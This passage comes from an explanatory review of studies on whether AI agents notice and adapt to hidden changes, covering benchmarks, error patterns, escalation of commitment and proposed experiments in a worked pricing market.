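| Standard | 43 | 23 | 33 |
| Tests required | 63 | 26 | 31 |
| Past cases left in view | 37 | 21 | 43 |

With more tests, the agents got slightly better at identifying what had changed, but their decisions did not improve, and GPT-6 Sol's score fell by 8 points. Wang and colleagues think the agents chose uninformative cases to test. Leaving past cases in view improved decisions a lot without improving recognition of the change, so it probably helped the agents with the task in general rather than with adapting.

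### Noticing the change

Models can drop a rule quickly when the feedback is clear. Most of the models in the card-sorting test by Li and colleagues beat the human participants, yet their errors were mainly perseverative, meaning that they sorted by the old rule after it had changed. A perfect player's errors would also be mainly perseverative, so this pattern alone isn't evidence of stubbornness. After each unannounced change, a perfect player sorts one card by the old rule, then guesses between the other two rules and is wrong half the time. If each rule would sort every card differently, a perfect player therefore makes about twice as many perseverative errors as other errors.

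The card test was easier to adapt to than a silent market shock, partly because the instructions warned participants that the rule could change.

The changes in Wang and colleagues' benchmark are harder to identify. Each hidden rule uses three of eight inputs. The change replaces one of the three with a new input and reverses the effect of another. Just before the change and again at the end, the agent reports which inputs matter and in which direction. Across 2,037 episodes, the reports compare as follows:

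| What the agent identified | Share of episodes |
| --- | --- |
| Both the replacement and the reversal | 6.8% |
| Only the replacement | 17.7% |
| Only the reversal | 4.1% |
| Neither | 71.5% |

Agents that fully identified the replacement missed the reversal in 72% of cases. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents can more easily revise which factors matter than how a familiar factor works. For example, an agent might realise that customers have started to care about delivery times but keep assuming that they like large packs, when they now prefer small ones.

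Most of the 71.5% is weak evidence of perseveration, though. Before the change, only 24% of reports named exactly the right three inputs, so many agents had never worked out the old rule. In 36% of episodes, the agent gave the same report before and after the change. GPT-6 Luna did so in 66% of its episodes, but only 21% of its reports before the change had named the right inputs. A better measure of perseveration would use only episodes in which the agent had correctly identified the old rule.

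In one episode, GPT-6 Sol tested the input whose effect had reversed but still missed the reversal. Sol was scheduling factory work and had to decide how strongly to intervene in each order. The best response to rising output was a milder intervention before the change and a stronger one after it. Sol tested two cases that differed only in the output trend, −1 in one and +1 in the other. The payoff for authorising overtime, a fairly strong intervention, was −0.08 in the first and 0.12 in the second, which suggested that rising output now required stronger intervention. Sol then met a real case with steeply falling output and chose the strongest intervention, which fit the old direction. It got −0.33 when it could have had 0.50. At the end, it correctly reported which input was new but still gave the old direction for output.

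Sol's test covered only two cases, and the best action was the same in both, although the output trend can range from −16 to 16. In the worked market, lowering the price from 60 to 59 would be similarly uninformative, because the firm would sell 11 units if its customers had stayed and about 10 if three quarters of them had left. Lowering it to 45 would be more informative, because the firm would sell 25 units in the first case and about 14 in the second.

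Agents may also see useful information and not use it. Engländer (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, placed ready-made solutions where agents would come across them. On one set of software tasks, agents found the solutions in 79–81% of runs and used them in 37–50%. On another, agents found documentation for a command that returned the complete solution in over 90% of attempts, but used the command in fewer than 7%. Engländer attributes this to a lack of curiosity. But an agent that considered the command cheating would have had a good reason to ignore it, so the low rate of use is weaker evidence of a failure to notice than it appears.

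### Finding the right explanation

An agent can know that something is wrong without knowing what. Singh and colleagues traced this in their tests on altered software, in which each model attempted every task five times. A judge model based on GPT-5.5 read each run and marked how far the agent got. It counted a change as recognised if the agent treated it as unexpected, as diagnosed if the agent identified the cause well enough to respond, and as overcome if a new approach removed the obstacle. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised changes equally often, but then did very differently:

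| Model | Recognised | Diagnosed | Overcome | Runs that repeated a failed approach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.6% | 78.5% | 77.5% | 9.8% |
| Grok-4.20 | 80.0% | 55.3% | 47.1% | 40.7% |

Grok lost 25 percentage points between recognising a change and diagnosing it, but only 8 between diagnosing it and overcoming it, so its main weakness was finding the explanation. When Grok found a new approach after diagnosing the change, it completed the task 64% of the time, compared with 20% when it found one without a diagnosis. Some of that difference may arise because problems that are easy to diagnose are also easy to solve.

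The comparison between the two models isn't quite fair, because GPT-5.5 ran at high reasoning effort and Grok ran without reasoning. Raising GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its success on altered tasks from 42% to 62%. Still, DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on 74% of them with reasoning turned off, about as often as GPT-5.5.

The same model can fail at different stages in different runs. In one task, GPT-OSS-120B had to create three files from a table, but an extra header line led its script to create a fourth. Singh and colleagues describe two runs, and the model noticed the extra file in both. In one, it read the table, found the header and rebuilt the files. In the other, it attributed the extra file to a blank line without checking, tried to delete a file that didn't exist and declared the task complete with four files still there. A tester who saw only the second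 run might conclude that the model can't diagnose such problems.

These tests can't show whether agents stay with a failing strategy because it worked before. The software was already altered when each task began, so although the agents had general expectations about how software behaves, no strategy had worked for them earlier in the run.

### Knowing without acting

Schmied and colleagues tested whether a model follows its own calculations. They asked the largest Gemma 2 model to calculate a UCB score for every option on each turn, including a bonus for rarely tried options, and to choose the option with the highest score. Its calculations identified the right option about nine times in ten. On those turns, Gemma chose that option only 24% of the time, and 64% of the time it chose the best of the options it had already tried. In the worked market, such an agent would correctly calculate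 that it should try 45 but would charge 60 again.

Gemma 2 is an old model and the bandit tasks never changed, so it's unclear whether current agents have the same gap after a shock. In Ye's test of changing tools, an instruction to switch after a failure alone greatly improved GPT-5.5's choices, so at least some of its poor choices did not come from a lack of ability.

A model may also repeat an action simply because the action appears in its history. When Schmied and colleagues filled the history with repetitions of one option, the smallest Gemma 2 model chose that option 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. The largest did so only 14% of the time.

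Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found a similar effect in six very small models (at most 1.7 billion parameters). The models saw a failed tool call and its error message. The probability that they would choose the same call from four options was 0.06 before the failed attempt and 0.54 after it. Most of the effect remained when Gumaan replaced the error message with one that didn't indicate success or failure, and about 83% of the effect came from having the text of the call in the history. Nine monthly reports that all contain "price 60" could likewise make a small model more likely to repeat that price, even if it has no attachment to its earlier decision.

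### Commitment to an earlier choice

To see whether a model escalates its commitment to its own earlier investments, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, adapted a classic psychology experiment to o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025. In the basic version, the model invests $10 million in one of a company's two divisions. It then learns how that division did over five years and divides another $20 million between the two. In a comparison version, a predecessor made the first investment. The researchers ran 6,500 trials in four situations, with these results after poor performance:

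| Situation | Trials in all | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single investor | 2,000 | $4.65 million to its own earlier choice, $5.18 million to a predecessor's |
| Adviser to an executive | 2,000 | Backed none of 500 plans to reinvest in the failing division |
| Two models deliberating | 500 | Escalated in 99.2% of trials as equals, 46.2% with one in charge |
| Executive under combined pressures | 2,000 | 69% of $50 million to the failing division |

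The single investor did the opposite of what escalation predicts. It gave most of the new money to the other division, and it gave slightly less to a failing division it had chosen itself than to one it had inherited.

Putting more money into a struggling project is a mistake only if its prospects don't justify the money. Suppose the firm has spent 2,000 developing a new product and needs another 1,000 to finish it. If the product will then earn 1,800, the firm should finish it. The project as a whole loses 1,200, but the firm gains 800 from that point on. If a shock cuts expected earnings to 700, the firm should stop. The 2,000 is gone either way and shouldn't affect the decision.

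Barkett and colleagues don't calculate what another dollar would earn in each division, so we can't tell whether $4.65 million was too much or too little. The comparison with a predecessor's choice helps because, if the prospects are the same, any extra money an agent gives to its own choice is a sign of commitment. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the researchers also told the responsible investor that its job was at stake.

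In the experiments with high escalation, all 500 deliberations followed poor results, and a predecessor never made the first investment. Without other cases for comparison, the two models might have favoured the same division for another reason. Some of the published figures also conflict, since the average shares listed for the two kinds of deliberation, 46.2% and 99.2%, repeat the escalation rates and can't produce the overall average of 48.7%.

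In the experiment with combined pressures, the model played an executive who had championed the failing division for over 20 years, was getting divorced and had to pay a child's college fees. The executive's stock options also depended on the division, so investing in it might have served the executive's own interests. The model had made none of the earlier decisions. The result shows that a strongly worded role can change how a model invests. It doesn't show which part of the role had that effect, or whether an agent becomes committed to a price after choosing it for months.

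### Four experiments to tell the causes apart

A tester could save the worked market at the end of month 9, when an agent has kept its price at 60 for three months after the shock, and continue it in several branches. Each branch would change one thing:

- Announce the shock by telling the agent that demand is now 70 minus the price.
- Before each decision, ask the agent how many units customers would want at prices of 60 and 45. The right answers are 10 and 25.
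- Delete the agent's notes but keep its sales figures.
- Hand the agent the same failing strategy, with the same figures and notes, as the work of another agent.

For the worked market, these are proposals, and the table gives predictions rather than results:

| Why the agent stays at 60 | Shock announced | Forecasts at 60 and 45 | Notes deleted | Strategy handed over as another agent's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
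| Doesn't open the sales report | Adapts | 40 and 55, unless the question makes it check | Stays | Stays |
| Takes the fall for bad luck | Adapts | About 40 and 55 | Stays | Stays |
| Thinks three quarters of customers left | Adapts | About 10 and 14 | Adapts only if the notes were the source of the error | Stays |
| Doesn't act on what it knows | Stays | 10 and 25, but charges 60 | Stays | Stays |
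| Feels bound by its own choice | Stays | 10 and 25, but charges 60 | Adapts if only the notes show that the choice was its own | Adapts |

The first two rows look almost the same, but a log of the agent's tool calls would show whether it opened the report. An agent that reads the report but never tries another price can only guess what demand would be at 45. The tester could make it charge 45 for one month and see whether it uses the new evidence.

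The software tasks in which Singh and colleagues announced the changes resemble the first branch, except that the agents learned of each change before the task began and never had to give up a strategy mid-run. The calculations that Schmied and colleagues requested are similar to the forecasts. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) uses a version of the handover. It presents a past decision that now looks wrong, either as the model's own or as somebody else's, and asks how strongly the model intends to change it. The model answers only this one question, whereas an agent in the worked market would already have made months of its own decisions.

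Gumaan's results suggest that deleting an agent's notes can make it more likely to repeat a mistake. Removing the failed attempt and restarting from a clean history made the small models repeat the same call 2.6 times as often. They were back in the situation that had led to the mistake, so they made it again. In the market, an agent that loses its sales figures along with its notes may choose 60 for the same reasons as in January. If the tester deletes only the notes and leaves the figures, they can see whether the notes were keeping the agent from adapting. Notes may have had that effect in the pricing test where some agents wrote themselves orders to change nothing.

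Each branch also needs a control in a market without the shock. An agent might change its price just because it received a message, so the tester should send the control agent a message of similar length saying that demand is unchanged. An agent that stays at 60 after the announcement may be bad at the arithmetic, which a competence check with the new demand curve would reveal.

An agent can have more than one reason for staying with a failing strategy. If it mistakes the fall for bad luck and its notes also forbid any change, announcing the shock or deleting the notes may not be enough alone. A branch that does both would reveal this.

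### Can the agent's reasons be trusted?

Reading what the agent wrote would take much less work than running extra branches, and for some purposes it's enough. If the agent writes "sold only 10 units", it has clearly read the report. If it writes nothing about sales, it may still have read the report, so silence is much weaker evidence that it didn't. The same problem affects the stages that Singh and colleagues counted, because an agent that worked out the cause without writing it down would count as having failed to diagnose it.

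Written reasons are less reliable as evidence of why the agent chose a price. Gemma 2 often wrote down the right calculation and then did something else. When Wang and colleagues left past cases in view, the average decision score rose by 10 points, but the agents' descriptions of the relevant inputs hardly improved, from 59.9 to 60.4 out of 100. The descriptions therefore don't explain why the decisions improved. The agents may have copied choices that had worked in similar cases without understanding the rule any better, or they may have learned how much each input mattered, which their reports did not cover.

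A stated reason is more useful if the tester treats it as a prediction of what the agent will do. An agent that believes three quarters of its customers have left should cut production to about 10 units and keep its price at 60. If it makes 40 units instead, that belief isn't guiding its decisions. GPT-6 Sol's mistaken report about the output trend passes this check because it fits the wrong choice Sol made in the factory.

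The tester can also edit the agent's stated reason. Suppose the agent wrote in its notes that the fall in sales is temporary. The tester runs one branch with the note unchanged and another with "temporary" changed to "permanent". If the agent lowers its price only in the edited branch, the note influences the decision. If it charges 60 in both, the note may still accurately record what the agent believed, but editing it isn't enough to change the price.
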